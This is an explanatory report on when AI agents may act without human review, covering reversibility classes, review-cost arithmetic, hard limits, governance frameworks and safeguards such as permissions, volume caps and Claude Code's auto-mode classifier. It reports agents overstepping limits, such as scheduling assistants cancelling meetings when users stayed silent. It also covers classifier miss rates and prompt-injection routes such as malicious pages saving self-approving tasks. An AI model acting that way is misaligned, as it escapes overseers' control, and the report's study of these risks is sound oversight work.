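Some email services hold a message for a short time after the sender clicks "Send". During that time the email meets all the requirements for restoration, since the text still exists, the sender can cancel it and the customer has received nothing. When the time runs out, the email goes from R1 to R4 without anyone doing anything. If the delay is a feature of the email app, it may not apply to an agent that sends messages directly through a connector.

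Deleting a message from the internal channel removes it from view, but colleagues may already have read it there or in a notification. Deletion can even make matters worse, because someone who read a wrong figure at 8:02 and finds no message at 8:30 may go on believing the figure. A visible correction is often better than deletion.

Calendar invitations are harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi class a message as R4 if its purpose is to reach outsiders, but if the notification is only a side effect, they classify the action by how easily the underlying change can be reversed. Inviting a customer to a meeting would be R4, while moving a meeting the customer already plans to attend could be R1, though both send the customer an email. Moving the meeting back doesn't help a customer who has already changed a train ticket. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.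 Until that guidance exists, it seems sensible to treat any calendar change that notifies an outsider as a sent message.

Two payment errors of the same amount can differ in how reversible they are. If the agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund the extra charge itself, at a known cost. But if the agent refunds the wrong customer, the company has to ask for the money back, and that person may refuse. The first error is R2 and the second is closer to R3.

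Payments also show how much work it takes to make an action reversible. TinyFish's *Commit Distance*, a company essay on overseeing agents, argues that an action is reversible only if an institution has set a deadline for the repair, said who must make it, provided a way to submit evidence and paid for the work. US credit card disputes meet all four conditions. While the card issuer investigates a qualifying billing error, the customer does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer must decide within two billing cycles and at most 90 days.

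When an agent buys the wrong product but acts within the authority its owner gave it, the purchase may not be a billing error. TinyFish's *What Rollback Doesn't Return* reports that Visa's April 2026 rules require sellers to keep order confirmations and cancellation policies for agent purchases for at least 120 days. The public list of dispute reasons still has none for a good product that the agent should not have chosen.

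### What repetition changes

An undo is useful only if somebody can notice the error and repair it before the undo expires. A person who sends an email and immediately sees the wrong name can use a 30-second undo window. The Monday task sends its emails shortly after 8:00, so if the account manager opens the sent folder at 8:15, the window has already closed.

Even a longer recovery window can expire before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose a weekly task deletes old customer messages, the trash folder keeps them for 30 days, and someone reviews the task once a quarter. If the agent has been deleting the wrong messages all quarter, the reviewer can recover messages from only the last four or five of the 13 runs. To be able to recover them all, the company has to either review the task at least once a month or keep deleted messages for longer than a quarter.

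Small edits raise a different problem because they accumulate. *The Write Side of the Agent* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an agent may make dozens of changes before a reviewer could see the first sign of trouble. If the agent runs on a schedule, this can continue over many runs. For example, an agent might update 20 different rows of a tracker every night for 30 nights before a colleague discovers that it has been misreading one column. Each edit was easy to reverse on the night it happened, but there are now 600 of them.

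Restoring the backup from before the agent's first nightly run would also erase a month of everyone else's work. Reversing the agent's edits one by one is safe only for rows that nobody has changed since. If somebody else edits any given row on 2% of days, a row the agent changed 30 days ago has a 45% chance of having been changed again. For about 150 of the 600 edits the agent made over the month, a person would need to compare versions and decide which to keep.

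Reversing an agent's edits one by one assumes that they are independent of each other. An agent that wrongly marks a customer as "leaving" on the third night may read that status on the fourth and leave the customer out of a renewal offer, and restoring the status will not send the offer. The log may be little help in finding such consequences, since it typically records which row the agent changed but not what information it relied on.

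Compensation also becomes less effective with repetition. A customer who receives a wrong reminder and a prompt apology will probably forget about it. After the fourth apology in two months, they may start looking for another supplier. R2 assumes that the loss is limited and knowable, but the loss after one apology doesn't show how large it will be after the fourth.

### Making actions easier to undo

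Companies can change how reversible an action is, usually by changing the tool. The simplest method is to add a delay. For example, the system could hold each reminder for two hours and let anyone on the team cancel it. The delay has to last until somebody checks, so two hours would be enough if a manager looks at 9:00, before the reminders go out, but not on a public holiday when nobody is checking.

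Staging extends draft-first mode to every tool the agent uses. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes a layer between the agent and its tools that turns emails into drafts, moves deleted files to the trash and places Slack messages in a review queue. The agent has to be told that its action is only pending, or it may mark customers as "reminder sent" while the emails are still unsent.

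The system can save a snapshot of stored data before each edit. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, the snapshot qualifies an action as R1 only if the software confirms beforehand that the snapshot exists. If saving it fails, the action goes back to its original, stricter class. The recovery experiments suggest saving both each row's old value and the value the agent wrote, so that a repair can skip rows that someone has edited since. If every entry also includes the run number, the company can undo one bad Monday run without undoing the others.

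Archiving is usually better than deleting. An agent that clears out a mailbox can move messages to an archive folder and leave permanent deletion to a person or to a later date. Summer Yue's agent would have done much less damage if it had only been able to archive. But archiving also means the company keeps data it may have promised to erase, so the archive needs an end date.

If the agent sends the emails last, a failure while posting the summary or updating the tracker happens before anything has reached a customer. The agent should mark a reminder as sent only after the email service confirms it.

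*Remediation*, an essay on recovering from damage by AI agents, discusses whether the agent itself should make the repair or whether it should be done outside the agent. An agent that misread the date column once may misread it again while fixing the result. A short script that writes back saved values doesn't have to interpret anything, and the company can test it on a copy of the tracker before it is needed.

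### How often agents do something irreversible

In a February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls, such as emailing a customer, appeared to be irreversible. The sample contained 998,481 calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, so 0.8% is about 8,000 calls.

That estimate has several weaknesses. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They saw each call in its context but could not follow a whole session, so they would have missed harm that builds up over many small edits. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents can make long series of changes to files before anything reaches a user. The sampling gave these agents extra weight because it counted calls rather than tasks. The figures are also about a year old.

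People's caution may also have kept the share low. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Any company that refused to let its agents send email would have lowered the share, which could rise as companies grant more permissions.

Even if accurate, the 0.8% figure is a share of actions, not tasks. At that rate, an agent that makes 125 tool calls in a run would take one irreversible action per run on average. The Monday task might make 200 calls, most of them to read rows and search for messages and 12 of them to send emails. That is 6% of its calls and 624 emails a year. If 1% of those emails are wrong, about six customers a year receive a wrong email.

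Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools, rather than its calls, that change nothing or have an exact inverse. Suppose the Monday task has five tools. Reading the spreadsheet, searching the mailbox and updating the tracker would qualify, but posting the summary and sending email would not, so the ratio is 0.6. Zhai and colleagues use this ratio to calculate a minimum expected number of irreversible actions, which would be 80 for 200 calls. The task actually takes 13, one post and 12 emails. The formula works only if the agent uses the irreversible tools at least as often as the others, which it doesn't in a task that mostly reads.

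### The three outputs of the Monday task

With Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the three outputs come out as follows.

| Output | Best available repair | What limits the repair | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summary | A visible correction in the same channel | Colleagues may already have acted on it | R2 |
| Tracker update | Writing back the saved old values | Later edits, and anyone who has relied on the new status | R1 until someone relies on it, then R2 |
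| Reminder emails | A correction or an apology | The customer has already received the email | R4 |

The summary's class depends on who can read the channel. If a contractor or customer can, posting the summary discloses information to outsiders and belongs in R4.

The tracker update is rated R1 only if the system saves the old values, the agent has permission to restore them and somebody checks the update before the sales team starts work at 9:00. The rating also depends on which other systems use the tracker. If the status "expired" automatically suspends a customer's account, a one-word edit cuts off that customer's access, and the update moves to R3.

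## Stakes, and a rule for letting an action run alone

Whether an action needs a reviewer depends on its stakes as well as its reversibility. The stakes are how much harm an uncaught error would do, and to whom. Suppose an agent misspells a customer's name in one email and quotes another customer's price in a second. Neither email can be recalled, and both belong in Waghmare and Sufi's class R4. The customer will probably soon forget the misspelling, but the company may lose both customers over the quoted price.

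### What makes the stakes high

Stakes rise with the size of the possible loss and the number of people affected. The loss can be money, time or something hard to price, such as privacy. A wrong figure in a mass email to customers can mislead far more people than the same figure in the internal summary, which only a few colleagues read.

The stakes also depend on who bears the loss and whether someone must answer for the action to a customer, a court or a regulator. A company that orders too much paper bears the loss itself, but a wrong date that makes a customer's service lapse harms someone who didn't make the mistake. A $200 error in an employee's pay can therefore be more serious than a $200 error in a sales forecast.

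Published frameworks differ on whether reversibility is part of an error's impact. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the likelihood of an error from its impact and counts reversibility as part of the impact. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats reversibility separately from criticality, which covers a task's importance and the severity of failure. Separating reversibility from criticality is more useful here, because either can be high while the other is low.

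| | Somebody can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | A wrong status in the tracker, before anyone has relied on it | A misspelled name in a reminder |
| High stakes | A $500,000 payment to the wrong supplier, queued on Monday for release on Friday | A reminder that discloses another customer's price |

The queued payment shows the danger of relying on reversibility alone. The finance team can cancel it with one click until Friday, but if nobody checks it by then, the payment goes through.

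The likelihood of an error is separate from the harm it does. An agent that only fills a name and a date into a template may almost never disclose a price, while one that writes freely after reading the whole mailbox may do so more often, but the disclosure does the same harm in either case.

### When a review is worth its cost

Without a reviewer, the expected loss per run is *p* · *L* · (1 − *r*). Here *p* is the chance that a run contains an error, *L* is the average loss from an error if nobody repairs it, and *r* is the share of that loss that people later recover, for example by posting a correction.

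A reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors before they take effect, which saves *p* · *d* · *L* · (1 − *r*) per run on average. If each review costs *c*, reviewing pays when

*p* · *d* · *L* · (1 − *r*) > *c*.

Considering cost alone, the agent should run without a reviewer once *p* falls below *c* / (*d* · *L* · (1 − *r*)). This rule is for deciding whether to check at all, while Lijo's model, from the discussion of drafts, is for deciding how long to spend checking each draft.

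A weak reviewer raises the threshold, which makes it easier to justify removing the review. A check that finds nothing isn't worth paying for, but the higher threshold doesn't make the agent safer. The rule only compares keeping the review with removing it, and the company may have better options, such as finding a reviewer who knows the customers or not using an agent for this action. If the expected loss without review is greater than the value of the work, the agent should not do the work alone, even when review costs too much.

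### The summary and the email

As an illustration, suppose a wrong internal summary wastes $400 of colleagues' time if nobody corrects it, and a later correction saves 90% of that. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 70% of errors and each review takes $3 worth of time. Reviewing then saves 0.7 × $400 × 0.1 = $28 for every error the agent makes, so it costs more than it saves once the error rate *p* is below 3/28, or about 10.7%. If the company sets *p* to the 95% upper limit from a record without failures, it needs 27 clean runs, or about six months of Mondays, before it stops reviewing.

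If the same reviewer produced the record, correcting for the 30% of errors they miss raises the requirement to 39 runs. The correction also makes the rule easier to use, because *p* · *d* is the rate at which the reviewer finds errors. The company can compare that rate directly with *c* / (*L*(1 − *r*)), which is $3/$40, or 7.5%, without estimating *d*. If the manager has to correct fewer than 7.5% of summaries over the long run, reviewing them costs more than it saves. The company still needs an estimate of *d* to know how many errors are getting through.

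Using the 95% limit is cautious. A calculation of average losses would normally use the expected failure rate, which is 10% after eight clean runs if every rate was equally likely beforehand. Waiting for 27 clean runs instead of eight adds 19 reviews, which cost $57 in total, a small amount for the extra caution on a weekly summary.

The result is much more sensitive to *r*. A correction saves 90% of the loss only if somebody notices the mistake, and the reviewer may have been the only person who would have noticed it. If recovery falls to 50% once the reviewer is gone, the threshold drops to 2.1% and the company needs 139 clean runs, which would take more than two and a half years at one run each Monday.

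Now suppose that a wrong email to a customer loses a contract worth $20,000 and that nothing can be recovered, so *r* = 0. With the same reviewer and the same $3 per review, the threshold is about 0.02%, or one error in 4,700 emails. Showing that the agent's error rate is below this threshold would take almost 14,000 emails without an error, or more than 22 years at 12 a week. The manager should keep reviewing the emails. Reviewing all 624 emails a year costs $1,872, so the reviews pay for themselves if they prevent one such loss every ten years.

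But *L* is the average loss over all errors, and most wrong emails don't lose a contract. If only one in 20 does and the rest do no harm, *L* is $1,000 and the threshold rises to 0.43%. About 700 clean emails would then be enough, which would take a little over a year to collect. A company will hardly ever let an email go out alone if it uses the worst case for *L*, and will do so too soon if it uses the typical case. Looking up what past mistakes in customer emails have cost is probably the most useful preparation.

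### Earlier thresholds for acting alone

The idea of letting software act once it is confident enough is more than thirty years old. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described agents that learned to sort email and schedule meetings by watching their user. An agent stored each situation with the user's action. When a new email or invitation arrived, it looked up the most similar stored situations, predicted an action and calculated its confidence. Confidence was high when those situations closely resembled the new one and the user had taken the same action in all of them.

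The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and recorded the action in a report the user could read. Maes and Kozierok suggested higher "do-it" thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. They also argued against starting with a highly autonomous agent, because users need time to learn how it makes decisions.

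In one test, seven agents handled several months' worth of meeting-scheduling problems. Their predictions became mostly correct, and they gave low confidence scores to almost all of the incorrect ones. The users were simulated, though, and real people are less consistent. The confidence score was also not a probability of being right, so users had to choose the thresholds by looking at past results.

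Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) instead derives the threshold from the harm each kind of mistake does. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Let *H* be the harm from acting when the user doesn't want it, and *B* the harm from not acting when the user does. Acting has the better expected result when the probability is above *H*/(*H* + *B*). If an unwanted appointment is nine times as bad as a missed one, the program should act only when the probability is above 90%. LookOut could also ask the user, which adds a second threshold. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two and acts above the higher one.

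Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California, tried this kind of delegation in a working office in 2000. Software assistants rescheduled users' meetings and volunteered users for presentations. The early version learned from its user's past answers when to decide without asking, and it also made the decision itself if the user didn't answer a question in time.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports three errors by scheduling assistants. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user didn't respond before a time limit. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

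A better estimate of *p* might have saved the director's meeting. The research meeting was lost because the software treated silence as permission, and no threshold can fix that. The 50 postponements followed a rule the assistant had learned correctly. Each one barely inconvenienced its user, but the rule ignored the people waiting in the meeting room. The researchers replaced this early version with one that planned ahead. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time and ask again, and it took into account the inconvenience to the other people at the meeting.

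### What an average leaves out

Under the rule, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1, so a $3 review would not be worthwhile. A large bank might accept that, but a company with $300,000 in its account would not survive the loss, so it could never recover the money through savings on reviews. It also couldn't learn the probability from its own record, since 1,000 emails without an error are consistent with an error rate of one in 330. The company could enter a larger *L* for a loss it can't survive, but it would have to guess how much larger, and it would still be guessing *p*.

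Errors can also occur together, as when an agent misreads a date column and gets all 12 reminders wrong. The average loss per email may be the same as with scattered errors, but the company must handle 12 angry customers at once, with perhaps two people to answer the phone.

Another objection is that the company may have no right to risk the loss. It saves $3 on each email it stops reviewing, while the customer bears part of the harm from a mistake. Counting the customer's full loss in *L* corrects the arithmetic, but the customer still hasn't agreed to the risk. This objection can go too far, because any business that sends invoices or delivers parcels imposes small risks on people without asking. It is weak when the mistake is a wrong date in a reminder, but much stronger when an agent might send somebody's medical details to a stranger, since money may not make up for that.

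The last objection is that a named person should make some decisions, even if the agent is rarely wrong. A job applicant who asks why the company rejected them deserves an answer from somebody who made the decision. X0PA, a recruitment software company that IMDA uses as a case study, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters for this kind of reason.

Accountability doesn't always require someone to approve each action, though. A manager who lets an agent post summaries can answer for that decision without reading every summary. Approval also adds little accountability if the approver had no real chance to decide. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which people without meaningful control are there mainly to take the blame. An account manager who has to approve 400 emails in ten minutes would be in that position.

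### Limits before the calculation

The best reply to these objections is to set hard limits first and apply the cost rule only to the remaining actions. The company decides which actions always need a person, such as ending a contract or sending health information, however many clean runs the agent has had. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar called "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for classes of work such as financial transactions. They argue that without a floor, careful agents lose business to agents that are faster and cheaper because they skip expensive checks.

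A hard limit can also be a cap. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, gives the example of an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000 and passes larger ones to a person. A cap makes the rule more reliable because the company knows the largest loss a single approval can cause. But 50 wrong approvals of $1,000 would still cost $50,000, so a recurring task also needs a cap on the total for each run.

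Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this for its monthly payroll, according to IMDA. Before each run, the human resources director authorizes the agent to use certain employee records and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The cap won't catch two employees' salaries being swapped, but it does prevent a loss large enough to bankrupt the company.

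Hard limits can also waste the owner's time. Lenny's Newsletter's *Grok Bot vs. OpenClaw* describes a customer support agent that prepares refunds but can't issue one until its owner confirms the payment request. Suppose the average refund is $20, 1% of refunds are wrong, and the owner catches 90% of those. Each review then saves 18 cents on average, which is less than the owner's time is worth. The limit makes sense for large refunds or a new agent. For small refunds, a cap of perhaps $50 per refund and $500 per day would protect the owner almost as well.

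An action can therefore run alone if no hard limit requires a person, the company can afford the largest loss one run could cause, and the action's recorded error rate is below the threshold. The order matters because the threshold is calculated from guesses, which may be wrong. If somebody enters $400 for a loss that is really $400,000, the cap on the loss from one run still applies.

### Singapore's framework and DeepMind's proposal

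Singapore announced the first version of its framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry. Version 1.5, which followed in May, recommends that organizations define checkpoints that require a person's approval. These can include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

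IMDA is stricter than the cost rule because it calls for approval if an action is either high-stakes or irreversible. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, which would cover even a two-line reminder from a fixed template. Under the cost rule, the agent could send that reminder without approval once it had a long enough record. IMDA's approach is easier to apply and doesn't depend on an estimate of *L*, but it produces more prompts and so more approval fatigue. IMDA recognizes that risk and suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

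The framework's most detailed example is Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, went into a tier where the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for help confirms it. Engineers see only a sample of these, in biweekly audits. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

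Dayos treats password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, while Waghmare and Sufi put password changes in R3 and would ask every time. Dayos's rating makes sense when the agent resets the wrong employee's password, because a second reset fixes the mistake. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may copy confidential files within minutes, and the confirmation step doesn't help because the impostor is the one confirming. The case study reports that the change saved $121,000 a year in license fees but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show which rating is better.

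Tomašev and colleagues are closer to the cost rule. They would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks with low criticality and high reversibility. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, agents would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. They also describe a floor below which tasks are so minor, certain and short that negotiating and verifying the delegation would take more effort than it is worth. This is the same comparison as that between *c* and the expected loss.

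Their proposal also covers how easily someone can check the result, which the cost rule reflects only indirectly through *d* and *c*. A reviewer can easily check an expiry date against the spreadsheet. Whether a reminder strikes the right tone is partly a matter of taste, so a reviewer may take longer to judge it and still be wrong.

For irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues want "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. Accepting liability makes sense when another company supplies the agent and can pay for the damage. In the Monday task, the agent belongs to the company that sends the emails, so stopping to ask is the only option. They report no experiment that tests the framework.

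### How one company drew the line

Asplund's *Operations at Whop on using Claude to ship product & automate ops* is an interview with a head of operations at Whop, a technology company moving into payments. One of this person's tasks is similar to the Monday task. Every day at 8:00, Claude Cowork searches Gmail and Slack for requests from payment partners and updates a shared spreadsheet with summaries and running totals.

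The head of operations first tested the task for about a week by comparing the spreadsheet by hand with the emails and messages known to have arrived. The instructions needed several changes, mainly to the keywords and the list of senders. After that, the task ran with no regular checks. Agents also post daily metrics to Whop's Slack channels without anyone approving the posts. They only draft emails to partners, and the head of operations checks each draft for accuracy, tone and compliance with policy before sending it.

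Seven clean daily runs would only support an upper limit of 35% on the failure rate, and Whop's record was weaker because the instructions changed during the test. The expected failure rate after seven clean runs is a more lenient measure, but at 11.1% it is still slightly above the 10.7% threshold for the illustrative summary. The evidence looks stronger if each message counts as a trial. If 100 partner messages arrived and the agent caught them all, the upper limit on the rate of missed messages would be about 3%. But the check covered only messages that the head of operations already knew about, so the head of operations and the agent could have missed the same ones.

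The head of operations was asked whether the task had missed anything since, and answered "Not yet". That is weak evidence, because nobody was systematically looking for missed messages. By contrast, a wrong number in the daily metrics has a good chance of being noticed, because many colleagues read and argue about them every day, so *r* is probably high.

Whop won't let partner emails go out unattended, however good the drafts become. Its head of operations would "always" want to be in the loop because the stakes are higher outside the company. The edits are mostly to tone, which suggests that the drafts contain few serious factual errors, and a cost calculation might eventually justify sending the most routine replies without review. People also remain responsible for security, compliance and money because "you can't point a finger at an AI".

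Whether work is internal or external is a convenient but rough guide to its stakes. In Asplund's *Head of Product Marketing at SaaS startup on automating product marketing*, a marketer lets agents send recurring research straight to Slack but reviews anything meant for customers or the company's leadership. A report to the chief executive is internal, but a wrong number in it could lead the company to cancel a product.

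## Unattended runs: what replaces the reviewer

If the account manager stops reviewing the Monday summary, the company loses someone who could reject it and who also noticed wrong figures, missing customers and runs that had failed without an alert. Several cheaper safeguards can each do part of that job, and the company needs to know what each one doesn't cover.

### Saved instructions are not consent

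A person who tells an agent "yes, delete it" usually knows what it is about to delete, but when a schedule starts a run, nobody has seen what the agent will propose. Anthropic therefore doesn't let a cloud task's saved prompt approve actions during the run. The trigger shows only that an authorized session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier.

Suppose a manager adds "I approve every email you send" to an agent's instructions in October. By March, one of the customers is suing the company, and sending that customer a cheerful reminder would be a mistake. The manager didn't know about the lawsuit when writing the instruction, so it can't count as a decision about this email. If the email needs live approval, the agent has to wait for it or leave the email unsent.

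The rule also protects against malicious web pages. Claude can create scheduled tasks during a conversation, so if saved text counted as consent, a malicious page could trick it into saving a task that contained its own approval. People can still give permission in advance, but they do it through settings that the software enforces, such as a standing approval for one kind of action.

Another program can start a cloud task and pass it text, such as an error report. Anthropic labels that text as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the trigger's secret key could give the agent orders.

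### Fewer permissions and a separate account

Removing the connectors a task doesn't need prevents the agent from misusing them. The Monday task needs four connectors, but Anthropic's default is to include every connector. If that adds a payroll system, the agent can write to payroll until somebody removes that connector. Limiting the run's internet access doesn't prevent this, because connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the limit.

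Users also need to recheck permissions when the product changes. Anthropic used to call these tasks routines. According to its *Automate work with routines*, in June 2026 the agent could push code only to branches whose names began with "claude/", unless users lifted the limit in the task's settings. By November, a line in the prompt could override that limit.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, enforces permissions outside the agent. Every tool call passes through a gateway that blocks anything no rule permits, and a rule against an action overrides any rules that allow it. The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent and can check the details of each call. For the Monday task, a rule could allow an email only if the recipient is on a list of current customers. That would stop a reminder from going to a stranger,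 but it wouldn't catch a wrong date in a reminder to the right customer.

Giving the agent a separate account makes its work easier to trace and stop. With Anthropic's cloud tasks, messages go out under the manager's name, so a colleague looking at the sent folder can't tell who wrote them. The manager's tasks also aren't shared with teammates, so if the manager is on a plane when a bad reminder goes out, a colleague can't open the task and pause it. An administrator can turn off scheduled tasks, but the main switch turns them off for everyone.

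GitLab gives each automation a service account and logs who changed the automation. With such an account, an administrator could cut off the Monday task without locking the manager out of email. The agent also wouldn't inherit permissions the manager holds for other work. Somebody still has to read replies sent to the agent's address, because customers who write back expect an answer.

### Caps on spending and volume

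Vendors set their own caps, mostly to control computing costs. Anthropic limits how many runs can start in an hour. When an account reaches its usage limit, further runs fail to start unless the organization has agreed to pay for extra use. Neither cap protects customers, since one permitted run could send 500 emails. A cap can also cause work to be missed, because the system drops GitHub events above the hourly limit instead of queuing them.

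The company therefore needs to cap the number of emails each run can send. The Monday task sends about 12 reminders a week, so the cap might be 20. If the agent misreads the date column and concludes that 300 contracts are about to expire, a run that stops at the cap avoids 280 wrong emails but still sends 20. It would be better to count the drafts before sending any, and to hold the whole batch if there are more than 20.

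If expiry dates fall at random, with an average of 12 a week, more than 20 would come up on about one Monday in 86. A limit of 20 would therefore cause a false alarm about once every year and a half, which is acceptable. A limit of 15 would hold the batch on about one Monday in six, and people would soon start releasing batches without checking them. A cap on volume would not catch a fault that affects one email in twelve.

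### An automatic approver

Claude Code's auto mode can take over some of the approving by screening actions with a second AI model, called a classifier. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go through without a check. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside services. A quick yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking runs first, then a slower step reconsiders whatever the filter flagged.

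Anthropic published the first error rates in 2026. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in which a real agent had gone further than the user wanted. With the slower step added, only 0.4% of harmless actions were blocked, but 17% of the dangerous ones were missed. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

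If the classifier checked all 200 tool calls in a Monday run, the quick filter alone would wrongly block 17 of them (8.5%). Adding the slower step would reduce that to about one (0.4%). Auto mode stops the agent and prompts a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With the quick filter alone, many Monday runs would come close to the 20-block limit with nobody there to respond. The slower step makes unattended work practical, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

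In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Saved instructions are full of phrases as broad as "Clean up the PR", so whoever writes them should name the actions the agent may take.

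Newer figures are more favorable to the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for most of its subscription plans. Hyrax, a software website, reports a test in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while human testers blocked 143 of the same commands (13.6%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier's 11% miss rate is not necessarily an improvement on the earlier miss rate of 17%, because the two tests used different actions.

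Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 and concluded that auto mode led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This is weaker evidence than the test because it covered only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded the harm. Users may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work than they approve manually.

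BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which auto mode did far worse. The test used 128 scenarios built around four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones.

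Part of the gap arises because the tests counted different actions. In the stress test, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that did, it still missed 70% of the risky ones. Vague requests probably explain much of the rest, since most of the misses Anthropic found also involved unclear consent. An AI model labeled the actions, with some human checking, and other judges might have labeled some of them differently. Still, an approver's miss rate evidently depends heavily on the task, so a company can't assume a published figure applies to its own approver.

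The remaining harm also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If that happens in one of every 100 Monday runs, an approver that misses 17% of dangerous actions lets one through about every 11 years, while an approver that misses 81% lets one through about every two and a half years.

For the Monday task, the miss rate matters less than the information the classifier receives. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also withholds the results of earlier tool calls, because they may contain malicious instructions. The classifier therefore receives the agent's email to a customer about a contract ending on April 3, but not the spreadsheet row that gives the date as April 30. Somebody else has to check that the email is accurate, because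 the classifier only checks whether the agent has authority to send it.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's cloud tasks had no approval prompts, and the agent could write through any included connector without asking, according to Anthropic's guide. By November, a run that opened a new session on Anthropic's servers normally began in auto mode, unless the organization had turned it off or the model didn't support it. A run that continues an existing conversation keeps that conversation's setting. After repeated blocks, a run waits for a person, so a reminder can sit unsent until somebody opens the session. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

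### Logs, and someone to read them

A log lets people find errors that the other safeguards missed, though it can't stop an action. In the AWS design, each entry contains the state before the action, the agent's reasoning, the tool and input it chose, the rule that allowed the call, and the result.

The Monday task would produce about 200 entries a week, and nobody will keep reading them all. The company should name one person to review a short list of exceptions at a fixed time. The list should include blocked actions, tool errors, skipped customers and anything over a cap. That person should also read one full transcript occasionally, because the list contains only what somebody thought to look for.

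Some products already filter which runs people see. OpenAI's Codex puts runs with findings in an inbox and automatically archives those with nothing to report. This saves time when there was nothing to find, but an agent that overlooks a problem also has nothing to report, so Codex archives that run with the rest.

A user can ask Claude why last night's task did nothing, and Claude will check the run's log for tool errors and refused permissions. The logged errors are better evidence than Claude's explanation of them.

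### Checking the outcome instead of the status

The label "Succeeded" only describes how a session ended, so a Monday run can get it without reading the mailbox. Archiving a successful session changes its status in Anthropic's history to "Cancelled", so a run with that label may still have sent its reminders.

The software can't easily check whether a run achieved its purpose, because it has no definition of the intended result. Somebody has to define that result and check for it in the systems the agent was meant to change. GitLab displays a success rate for each automation, but doesn't specify in its announcement whether a run must achieve the intended result to count as successful.

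For the Monday task, a short script could run at 8:30 under a different account and check the results without using the agent's own report of the run. It would list every customer whose contract expires within 30 days, remove those who have already had a reminder, and check that the sent folder has exactly one email to each of the others. It would then compare the dates in those emails with the spreadsheet, check that the tracker agrees, and confirm that the channel has a summary with today's date. If the spreadsheet shows 12 customers due a reminder and the folder has only 11 emails, the script would report the missing name.

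This check finds omissions, duplicates and wrong dates, including many errors the automatic approver can't detect. It can't detect problems with tone, and it fails if the spreadsheet is wrong. It has to report every week, even when it finds no errors, because otherwise silence could mean the script has stopped.

Invented cases test the task from start to finish. AWS mixes a small number of them into real traffic, checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order, and keeps the results out of the ordinary statistics. The company could add two invented customers to its spreadsheet, both with a colleague's email address. One has a contract about to expire and should get a reminder, while the other renewed last week and should get none. The colleague's inbox then shows whether the task handled both correctly.

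### Review that shrinks in stages

Companies can move gradually from reading every output to reading none. Utah began a public test of this approach in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

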